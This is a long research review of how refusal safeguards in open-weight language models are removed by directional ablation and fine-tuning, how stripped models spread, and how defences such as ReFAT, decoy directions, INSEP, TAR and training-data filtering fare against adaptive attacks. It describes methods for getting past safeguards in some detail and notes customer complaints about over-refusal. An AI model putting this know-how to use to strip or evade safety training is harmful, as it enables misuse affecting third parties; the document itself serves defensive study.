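If developers were making refusal harder to remove, attackers would need better methods to get the same results. Young tested whether refusal had become harder to remove by comparing five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied the same kinds of edit to each pair with nominally the same computing effort, then sent the edited models 972 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to count how many they still refused.

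Safeguards were harder to remove from the newer model in some comparisons and easier in others. After edits that remove one or more directions, the change in remaining refusal from the older model to the newer one ranged from −1 to +37 percentage points, where a positive figure means the newer model kept more of its refusals. After a second class of edits, which doesn't rely on finding a direction, the change ranged from −26 to +34 points.

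A positive figure could have causes other than better safety training. In three of the five pairs, the newer model refused 13 to 18 percentage points more of the requests before any editing. The models in a pair also differ in architecture and training, and often in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any steps a developer took to protect refusal.

Chance is a bigger problem, because the search for a good edit is partly random and Young ran it only once for each combination of model and method in the four pairs of larger models. Repeating the edits on the smallest pair changed the remaining refusal by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. One 14-point difference between the older and newer model disappeared. If the larger models vary as much, only one pair shows a clear change, and only for edits that remove directions.

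The choice of test requests mattered too. Edits that remove directions appeared to leave more refusal in the newer Gemma model only because of 200 requests about malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test collections, they left less. No person checked the judge's decisions on edited models, and Young switched off the models' reasoning, which can also contribute to refusal.

A fixed search also underestimates what a more persistent attacker could do, so the remaining refusals don't measure how well a model is protected in the real world. A separate classifier labeled only about three quarters of the larger edited models' replies as harmful, among those the judge didn't count as refusals. Even with these limits, the results give developers good reason not to assume that a new release will resist editing better than the last one.

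### Who shares and sells stripped models

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to edit one themselves, because they can download one. In July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article in the news outlet Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

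Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed doesn't necessarily break this rule, since it may not have been designed for any of those purposes. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The version's name advertised it for offensive cyber work, but other models with similar marketing stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed only that one.

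Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering stripped models to everyone. If one skilled person uploads a well-edited model, thousands of others can use it without understanding how the edit works. A new method could therefore have a large effect even if it is difficult to use, and making editing easier for beginners might add little to what they can already download.

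Companies also sell access to models with weakened safeguards. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) reported in early September that a Palo Alto startup had launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. Z.ai had released the original only in August. The startup advertises its version for offensive cyber work and other testing that most models refuse to do, though a spokesperson said its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

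According to Wright, the startup seems to be targeting developers who find mainstream models too cautious. Many customers had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Over-refusal therefore creates a market for stripped models among people who mean no harm, some of whom would presumably stay with an ordinary model if it refused fewer harmless requests.

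No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August, the government introduced voluntary pre-release checks, but these exempt open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

The startup also advertises on its website that the edit leaves everything else alone, so the original model's reasoning and coding abilities carry over unchanged. This is some evidence that customers value precision. But the startup is describing its own product, and the changes in decision-making found by *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* are a reason to doubt the claim.

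### Why uploads and downloads do not measure harm

The 6,500 figure shows that stripped models are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how much harm they cause. One original model can account for many uploads, because people share it in different sizes and file formats. The total is also weak evidence of how popular editing or fine-tuning is, because a model tagged "uncensored" may have had its refusals removed by either method.

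Download counts have similar problems. They can include safety researchers, automated programs and people who just want an answer about a prop knife. They also miss some users, since anyone with a copy can pass it on or run it privately for years. Most importantly, harm depends on what a few people do, so a single download by a capable criminal might cause far more harm than a thousand by novelists.

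The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusal only "turns a model into an answering machine". This is a fair point about intent, but the consequences depend on what the answers contain and who is asking.

A model that agrees to help may still do the task badly. In one experiment that Young cites, removing refusal raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

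Reports of attacks would be more informative than downloads, but they are incomplete. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert considered that a point against banning open models. The lack of attributions is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is much weaker evidence than a lack of attacks would be, because investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. A month is also a short time.

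### What models can do without their safeguards

Researchers can measure a stripped model's abilities more directly than its effects on the world. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous help Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters could give before and after their safeguards were removed. They called the difference the safety gap.

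Testing this directly would require dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be risky to publish. The researchers instead combined two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is measured with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that a model answers. A model scores zero overall if it refuses every dangerous question or gets every multiple-choice question wrong.

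On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but without safeguards they complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy hardly changed, so safety training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81, so the same loss of refusal matters more in a more knowledgeable model. The gap between scores with and without safeguards also grew with size in the Qwen models.

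Most original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only those could conclude that a larger model was no more dangerous than a smaller one. For this reason, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should test open-weight models with and without safeguards.

The score is only a rough estimate. Its two parts are measured on different questions, and a model that can pick the right answer from four options may not be able to guide someone through a difficult laboratory procedure. A model that always complied but guessed at random would be right 25% of the time and still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overestimate danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also studied only two model families, both now old and without safeguards designed to resist tampering. The study is strong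 evidence that models that refuse dangerous questions still have the knowledge to answer them, but much weaker evidence of how useful that knowledge would be to an attacker.

### What does precision add to cheap fine-tuning?

When Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction, they argued that better edits were little cause for worry because attackers had never needed them. Later research gives this argument considerable support. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that either a small fine-tuning run or a single edit can strip refusal, because the underlying capabilities remain in the weights. If fine-tuning already takes a model from answering almost no harmful requests to answering most of them, a better edit can't improve on it much.

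Some models require even less effort. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their result still suggests that weak safeguards mattered more for this model than any recent advance in editing. Stokel-Walker adds that in separate Anthropic tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions.

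The best evidence that better editing methods have made safeguards easier to strip concerns the quality of the model's answers afterward. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions before and after removing their safeguards, and had another language model rate the answers. Fine-tuning usually lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, while directional ablation left them almost unchanged. An attacker presumably wants a model that still answers questions well, so this looks like a real advantage for editing.

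But the loss of quality from fine-tuning may be avoidable. It also appeared when the researchers used only harmless training examples, which suggests that some of it came from how they trained the models and not from removing refusal. It was smaller in larger models, which a serious attacker would probably choose. The comparison leaves out the largest Llama model because the researchers couldn't apply the edit to it. Fine-tuning has also improved since the earliest attacks. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a series of methods that reduced this loss, including a recent one that preserves the model's usefulness.

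On the multiple-choice test, neither fine-tuning nor editing had much effect on accuracy, so by that measure the edit's extra precision made almost no difference. The two tests gave different results because choosing an option requires less of a model than writing a good answer. Which result matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for one fact may not mind clumsy writing, but someone using a model as an agent over many steps needs it to remain reliable throughout, which trivia questions don't test.

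Editing may matter more for models with stronger safeguards. Some developers have tried to make models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that editing could get past defences of this kind. If a defence does block fine-tuning, editing can no longer be dismissed on the grounds that fine-tuning is a cheap way to remove safeguards.

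A selective edit could also be harder to detect. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) showed that an edit can remove refusal on one subject while leaving it intact on others, so broad safety tests may miss the change.

These arguments mostly compare editing with fine-tuning. They don't show that recent edits are much better than earlier ones, which the claim about method reuse requires. The edit in Dombrowski and colleagues' study was based on the 2024 method and already caused almost no loss on their trivia test, so a refinement that better protected the model's other abilities would have had very little damage left to prevent. Such a refinement could still help on harder tasks, or on newer models where the original method leaves more refusal in place, but that would need a separate test.

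To measure how much an edit's precision matters, researchers would need to remove refusal from copies of the same model using fine-tuning, an early editing method and a more selective one, with the same budget for each. They would then compare how well the models perform demanding tasks, as well as whether they agree to help.

Suppose the original model scores 0.03 on the measure of dangerous capability. All three stripped versions comply with 90% of requests, but their accuracy is 70% after fine-tuning, 74% after the early edit and 75% after the selective edit. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives scores of 0.63, 0.666 and 0.675. The selective edit raises the original model's score by 0.645, but that is only 0.045 more than fine-tuning does and 0.009 more than the early edit does. A paper that reported only the 0.645 would make the selective edit look responsible for an increase that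 either of the other methods would mostly have produced.

Differences this small would be hard to detect. The amount of refusal left in Young's small models typically differed by 9 points between two runs of the same search, so researchers would need to run each method many times. They would also need people to check a sample of the answers, since an automatic judge can't reliably tell a useful answer from one that only sounds confident.

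Even a careful experiment would show only what a method makes possible. To study actual use, researchers could record which methods people used to make popular stripped models, and whether uploaders switched to a more selective method after its publication. Platforms could help by recording how uploaders modified their models. It would be much harder to learn whether the switch led to more misuse. Investigators would have to identify the particular model behind an attack, which few attackers have any reason to disclose, and work out whether an older version would have been good enough.

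## Can refusal be trained to survive edits to the model's internals?

Training can make refusal survive standard directional ablation, at least in fairly small models. One method cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 92.5% to 0.2%. But the protection often weakens when an attacker adapts to the defence or edits the model in another way. Most methods also make a model slightly less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

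### Learning to refuse without the signal

Adversarial training attacks a model during training so that it learns to withstand the attack. This usually takes a lot of compute, because the trainer has to search repeatedly for successful attacks. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found a substitute that takes less compute. They compared activations for harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak, and found that all four pushed the activations roughly away from the refusal direction. When they restored the refusal signal to its usual level, the jailbreaks stopped working. The trainer could therefore simulate a jailbreak by subtracting the refusal direction from the activations, without searching for an attack.

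Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on about 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and a similar number of harmless ones paired with helpful answers. For a random share *p* of the harmful requests, the program removes the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse:

loss on harmful requests = −p log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal, direction intact)

The loss is low only if the model refuses in both conditions, so the model has to learn to detect harmful requests from some other signal. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the program recalculates it every four steps.

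With the direction removed, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 53% of requests before ReFAT and 10% after it. The rate fell from 86% to 21% in Mistral-7B and from 93% to 19% in Gemma-7B. Training Llama on the same refusals without removing the direction left the rate at 51%, so training on refusals alone wasn't enough. ReFAT barely changed scores for knowledge and conversation, or the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models answered. It also made most of the jailbreaks less successful, although some still worked by steering the model into Italian or slang. The test of direction removal used one fixed procedure that wasn't adapted to the defence.

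Under attack, the trained Llama sometimes opened in a cheerful, compliant tone but then declined, so its refusal evidently no longer depended entirely on the first few words of its response.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the refusal direction at random places during training. It selects each layer with probability one half, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so any one activation loses its refusal signal about a quarter of the time. It also trains the model to recover from answers that have already begun harmfully.

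The paper's main result is a drop of about 95% in successful attacks across six kinds of attack, most of them jailbreaks. For direction removal alone, the attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 79% to zero in Gemma-7B, but only from 90% to 37% in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3 remained protected when the researchers found the direction in four other ways. They recalculated the direction on the defended model, as a competent attacker would, but did not test an attacker who kept adapting, and they treated fine-tuning as out of scope.

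This training costs more in ordinary use. Llama-3's conversation score fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10, though ordinary refusal training on the same data had already lowered it to 6.3. Mistaken refusals depended on how the coin was weighted:

| Chance of heads | Direction removal succeeds | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 29% |
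| 1 | 0% | 50% |

(The 3% is for the same setting that gives 0.2% in the paper's main results.) Nearly all the gain in protection occurs between 0.3 and 0.5, which suggests that a developer could easily choose a setting that makes the model refuse more harmless requests but adds little protection.

Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does. The attack then succeeded 76% of the time, and they report that the recalculated directions were unstable. This is hard to reconcile with the results for ReFAT, and suggests that the effect of this kind of training depends on the details of how it is done.

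### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in one or two stock sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that this concentrates refusal in one easily found signal (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025). Labunets later found something similar for the opening words of refusals.

They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests with longer replies written by GPT-4o, mixed with 5,711 ordinary exchanges. Each reply to a harmful request gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains why. For example, a model asked how to fake email addresses for a phishing attack first explains what email spoofing is.

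After direction removal, the defended Llama-2-7B still refused 93% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the undefended model. Two small defended Qwen models refused 91% and 97%, compared with 15% and 14% for their undefended versions. The attack lowered refusal by at most 9 percentage points in the defended models and by 78 to 80 points in the undefended ones. The researchers recalculated the direction on each defended model and reported results for the most damaging choice that left most replies coherent. They tested no other type of attack.

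Before any attack, the training had only small side effects. Scores on a knowledge test fell by about one point, the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and refusals got longer. The attack itself did more damage to the defended models. Llama-2's knowledge score dropped from 46% to 42%, and 11% of its replies were no longer coherent. The judge sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals.

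Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the result using the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The attack shrank this distance in every model, but by less in the defended ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-2 the averages ended up farther apart in the undefended model (83 units), which had mostly stopped refusing, than in the defended model (61 units), which still refused almost everything.

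The two broadest later comparisons of defences include neither extended refusals nor the random-removal method, so the lack of a published break is weak evidence that either is hard to break.

### Misleading the search

An attacker who wants to remove a direction has to find it first, usually as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave refusal where it is and corrupt this estimate. Their method takes over a few neurons, small computing units within a layer, that contribute little to the model's output. Harmful requests then trigger a strong extra signal at right angles to refusal, and the attacker's estimate contains both:

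d = refusal part + decoy part

If the refusal part has length 3 and the decoy part length 4, the cosine between the estimate and the refusal direction is 3/5, or 0.6. If the decoy part has length 30, the cosine falls to about 0.1, so the attacker removes a direction that is almost entirely decoy.

A small cosine doesn't by itself protect refusal, however. If a request's activation were exactly (3, 30), removing the direction of (3, 30) would erase the whole activation, including its refusal component. The researchers therefore tune the decoys against a simulated attack until the model behaves much the same with and without the removal. On Llama-3-8B, random decoys lowered the success rate of standard ablation only from 85% to 72%, while tuned decoys lowered it to 1.8%.

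The more widely quoted fall in attack success rate, from 88.7% to 18%, was measured with an automated tool that edits the weights. When the attacker knew about the decoys and adapted over several rounds, the worst-case attack success rate was 65%. Against the best trained defence in the same test, the rate was 58%, so this attacker succeeded more than half the time against all the trained defences.

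Adding decoys takes about two minutes per run on a single processor and leaves the rest of the model's weights unchanged, although finding good settings takes several runs. With decoys, Llama-3's knowledge score fell by about one point, its conversation score from 7.9 to 7.4, and its compliance with harmless requests that look harmful from 95% to 92%. Standard ablation succeeded less than 10% of the time in all six model families in the main comparison.

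More decoys are not simply better. If a fixed total strength *B* is spread evenly over *k* independent decoy signals, each has strength

B / √k

so four signals are each half as strong as one. When Muhamed and colleagues went from one group of decoys to four, an attack that removed a single direction became more successful, rising from 10% to 27%, while one that removed many fell from 5% to 2%. A developer has to guess which attack is coming.

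The threat model also assumes that the attacker never had the undefended weights. That is reasonable for a developer who adds decoys before the first release, but less so for a hosting platform, which Muhamed and colleagues also have in mind, because attackers can use the original instead of the platform's hardened copy if the original is already in circulation.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) instead disguises refusal by replacing the activations that trigger it with random stand-ins. It also adjusts the parts of the model that read these activations, so that behaviour should stay the same. Compared with an undefended model, refusal after abliteration was only 2.16 points higher in Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher in Gemma-2-9B, where the method reduced usefulness more.

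A third way to spoil the estimate is to make harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction the attacker would find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how well that direction separates the two groups:

separability = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances)

If the averages are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, separability is 64/8, or 8. With averages of 6 and 5 and the same variances, it is 1/8, and the direction carries little information about which requests are harmful. INSEP trains the model to lower this number while keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests.

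On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP cut the average harm score after standard ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, and after an automated weight edit from 0.85 to 0.17. Mistaken refusals rose by about one percentage point. The attacks mostly used requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data, but the defence also held in a test with entirely separate requests. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model.

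### Results from other researchers

Muhamed and colleagues also re-tested older defences on Llama-3-8B, using copies that had already been released. The comparison below includes representation bending, a 2025 method that reshapes activations during training:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Standard ablation succeeds | Automated weight edit succeeds | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
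|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 85% | 60% |
| Representation bending | 5% | 1% | 98% |
| Decoys | 2% | 18% | 92% |

ReFAT did even better against standard ablation than its developers had reported, but gave almost no protection against the automated edit. Both attacks target refusal directions, so resisting one attack is weak evidence that a defence will resist another, even a similar one. On Mistral-7B, representation bending lowered the success rate of standard ablation only from 86% to 81%, although its results here look excellent.

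Even without a defence, the attack's success rate varies between papers. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B succeeded 53% of the time for Yu and colleagues, 85% for Muhamed and colleagues and 92.5% for Xie and colleagues. A fall to 10% in one paper and to 2% in another therefore doesn't establish which defence is better.

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained INSEP and six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then applied the same five attacks to each. Their score multiplies three quantities:

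score = (1 − average harm) × (worst of three measures of reply quality) × (share of knowledge retained)

The quality measures are coherence, answering the question asked, and not refusing harmless requests. They made a large difference for Truong's aliases, which reduced average harm on Gemma-2-2B to 0.007 but left the model answering directly only 17% of the time.

INSEP had the highest average score. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models, and every other rival defence did so on at least two. Brugere and colleagues, who invented INSEP, ran the other defences at their published default settings, which were not chosen for most of these models. Most of the defences they tuned improved, by up to 0.32. One of the five attacks also forces the model's opening words. INSEP trains the model for this, but Brugere and colleagues note that the other defences do not. The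 ranking is therefore less certain than the broader finding that a defence developed on one model can fail on another.

### Edits that look elsewhere

A defence may also pass its tests because refusal has moved to a part of the model that the attack doesn't search. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to bring its average activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together, an idea close to INSEP's. They then removed directions one after another and counted how many removals it took to bring the refusal rate for harmful requests reliably below 30%.

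Under the usual search rule, the original model needed four removals and the trained model needed 11. This advantage reversed when the researchers widened the search. The trained model then needed only three removals, while the original stayed above the threshold through all 20. A wider search does not always strengthen this kind of attack, because each choice affects the next. The trained model's advantage also did not carry over to a small Qwen model. Merchan and colleagues conclude that training had probably shifted refusal towards places the usual search leaves out.

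ReFAT held up better in the same study, but models trained with it refused more than 20% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the original. Young cites a similar case in a 7-billion-parameter model, where adversarial training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it out.

All of these defences face a further problem, because some newer edits don't look for a direction. A decoy protects refusal by corrupting the attacker's estimate of the direction, so it doesn't help against an attacker who never makes that estimate. Young warns that defences built around direction-finding may lose value for this reason. Training a model to refuse without its usual signal might work better against these edits, since it changes how the model refuses and not just what an attacker measures. That is a guess, because none of the experiments described here tested a defended model against this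 class of edit.

*Fool's Gold* uses deception differently. It assumes an attacker will remove refusal, and trains the model so that most of its answers to dangerous questions are false once that happens. This wouldn't depend on hiding refusal, and the paper suggests combining it with defences that hide it. None of the methods in this section is designed to withstand an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

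### Robustness and readability

The difference between average activations is also a basic tool in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal (2025)* uses it to compare how different kinds of safety training represent refusal. On a model with decoys, this measurement would mostly pick up the decoys, and a researcher who didn't know about them could draw the wrong conclusion about how the model refuses.

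How serious the conflict is depends on what researchers want to read from the model's internals. Merchan and colleagues trained simple probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The best probe was about 99% accurate in every version of their model, including those trained to bring the representations of the two groups together and those trained with ReFAT. They point out that a model has to keep some information about harmfulness to refuse selectively. A company that uses a probe to flag dangerous requests could therefore probably retrain it on a defended model.

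An accurate probe can detect harmfulness in a model's activations, but it doesn't reveal how the model turns harmfulness into a refusal, which is harder to find out. Brugere and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers reshaped activations to evade this kind of classifier while preserving the model's behaviour, so the reassuring result from one small model may not hold for every defence.

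Defences against harmful edits could also make harmless ones more damaging. A developer who wants fewer mistaken refusals may need to edit the directions behind them, which could be harder to do safely if the defence entangles refusal with other abilities. The loss of coherence in the models with extended refusals suggests this. Decoys seem to interfere less. After adding them to Llama-3, Muhamed and colleagues removed a separate direction associated with mistaken refusals. Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful rose from 92% to 99%. Standard ablation became no more successful, but the automated weight edit's success rate rose from 18% to 22%.

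Developers can keep the original model and a record of what they changed, so the decoys need not mislead their own researchers. Outside researchers have only the released weights. Publishing a guide to the decoys would help them, but also anyone trying to get past the decoys. Sharing the original privately with vetted researchers would avoid that, but would make the research less open.

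## Do defences built against fine-tuning hold up?

Defences built against fine-tuning mostly do not hold up. Safeguards trained to survive it have looked strong in their developers' tests but much weaker in other researchers' tests, and several fail when an attacker edits refusal directions instead of fine-tuning the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up much better, because an edit can't supply knowledge that the model never had. But filtering works only where harm depends on specialised knowledge, and a user who has a document containing that knowledge can paste it into the prompt.

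Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. An attacker's examples might be harmful requests paired with helpful answers, or text about a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, whereas editing a refusal direction only changes how the model uses what it has already learned. Fine-tuning is also cheap, so a developer who wants a tamper-resistant safeguard, one that survives deliberate changes to the model, has to plan for it.

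### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for fine-tuning by attacking it during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, this scrambled the model's activations for text related to weapons. The program then repeats a cycle. It makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful ability the copy has regained. Finally it adjusts the original model so that the next attack will regain less. The goal is to

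minimise a × (harmful ability after a simulated attack, averaged over attacks) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where *a* and *b* set the balance between safety and usefulness. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing. TAR therefore finds the adjustment that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

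The defence depends heavily on how its training measures success. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model only for increasing the attacker's prediction error, it learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They then rewarded the model for staying uncertain about the next word, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

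They tested the result on WMDP, which consists of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The original Llama-3-8B answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. With each of the four other methods in the comparison, accuracy after the attacks averaged at least 61%.

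TAR reduced the biosecurity model's accuracy on general knowledge from 67% to 55%. It was also much less effective at protecting refusal than at restricting knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% for the model trained with TAR to refuse, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score before any attack was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those used in training.

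### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on the released TAR model, using its developers' code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of training such as the order of the examples. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

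The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they weren't wrong. But an attacker can repeat the same attack until it works. If four runs leave accuracy at 25% and a fifth raises it to 65%, the average is 33%. That looks like a successful defence, but the attacker keeps the fifth model. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined gave an average over 28 attacks as its main result, and 20 of those were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings.

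Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks worked more consistently with standard fine-tuning software than with the developers' code. An earlier TAR model scored at chance on the biosecurity questions in their usual format, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the whole answer. Nobody had attacked that model, so it must have kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

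Qi and colleagues also found that prediction error during the attack still jumped in the first few steps, but that an attacker using slightly different settings could avoid the jump and recover most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their measure to try to remove a similar weakness. The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, according to Qi and colleagues, but the revised version claims hundreds.

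In their most informative test, they fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology text that the method was meant to leave alone, and its accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. If a model has lost a piece of knowledge, text that doesn't contain that knowledge shouldn't restore it. Related biology could help with a few of the questions but is unlikely to account for most of the recovery. TAR seems to have made the knowledge hard to reach without removing it.

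### Noise and circuit breakers

Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations for harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that a defended Llama-2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated this test, shuffling the examples differently in each run. At two of the three settings they tried, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo much of the defence.

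Circuit breakers work on a similar principle. They train a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, which should disrupt the model's next computations. They resist jailbreaks well, but in Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than against the model with ordinary refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge about biological threats and found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid them.

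### When the attacker edits directions instead

All of these defences are designed to resist fine-tuning or jailbreaks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested several of them against an edit that removes a refusal direction from the weights. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 79% to 98% with the defences and 99% without any. Young cites these figures as evidence that the defences don't carry over to such edits.

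Those figures need some interpretation. The researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted the request as answered if any version worked. They therefore measured what a persistent attacker might eventually get, and not how often one edited model would comply. The result also depended heavily on how they judged the answers. They used the same collection of requests twice, with a different judge and a different sample of requests each time:

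| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Edit succeeds, first judge | Edit succeeds, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 26% | 83% |

SEAM is a defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. With the first judge, the researchers also tested a single version of the edit, chosen in advance. It succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, compared with 5% for TAR with no edit. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the full search against TAR on another collection, HarmBench, with a success rate of 33% in one table and 77% in another.

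SEAM therefore gives little protection against direction edits. TAR may give a fair amount, though the exact figure is unreliable. Even against fine-tuning, the defences in this comparison differed widely. One fine-tuning attack succeeded 77% of the time on the undefended model, 76% with RepNoise, 73% with SEAM and 50% with TAR. Adding a defence designed for direction edits to TAR lowered the success rates further, to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the direction edit.

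The researchers' explanation is that these defences, like ordinary refusal training, leave harmful knowledge in the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that testing only for resistance to harmful fine-tuning gives an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal representations at much lower cost than fine-tuning it.

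### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. They searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every such document, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective filter passed some of these documents to a classifier and put back the ones it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

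The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for how their training data was filtered. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To test tamper resistance, they fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models trained on filtered data resisted this over ten times longer than models with the best earlier defences, which attackers could usually undo within a few hundred steps.

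Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Filtering therefore passed the kind of test that TAR and RepNoise had failed.

This is also why better editing can't defeat filtering the way it defeats refusal. An editor usually computes a direction from the model's own activations, so removing that direction adds no facts to the model. Suppose two models refuse to explain a laboratory method, and only one was trained on the relevant papers. After the same edit, both will try to answer, but the model that wasn't trained on the papers can only guess or piece something together from general biology. On the measure Dombrowski and colleagues used, accuracy times compliance, the edit raises compliance but not accuracy.

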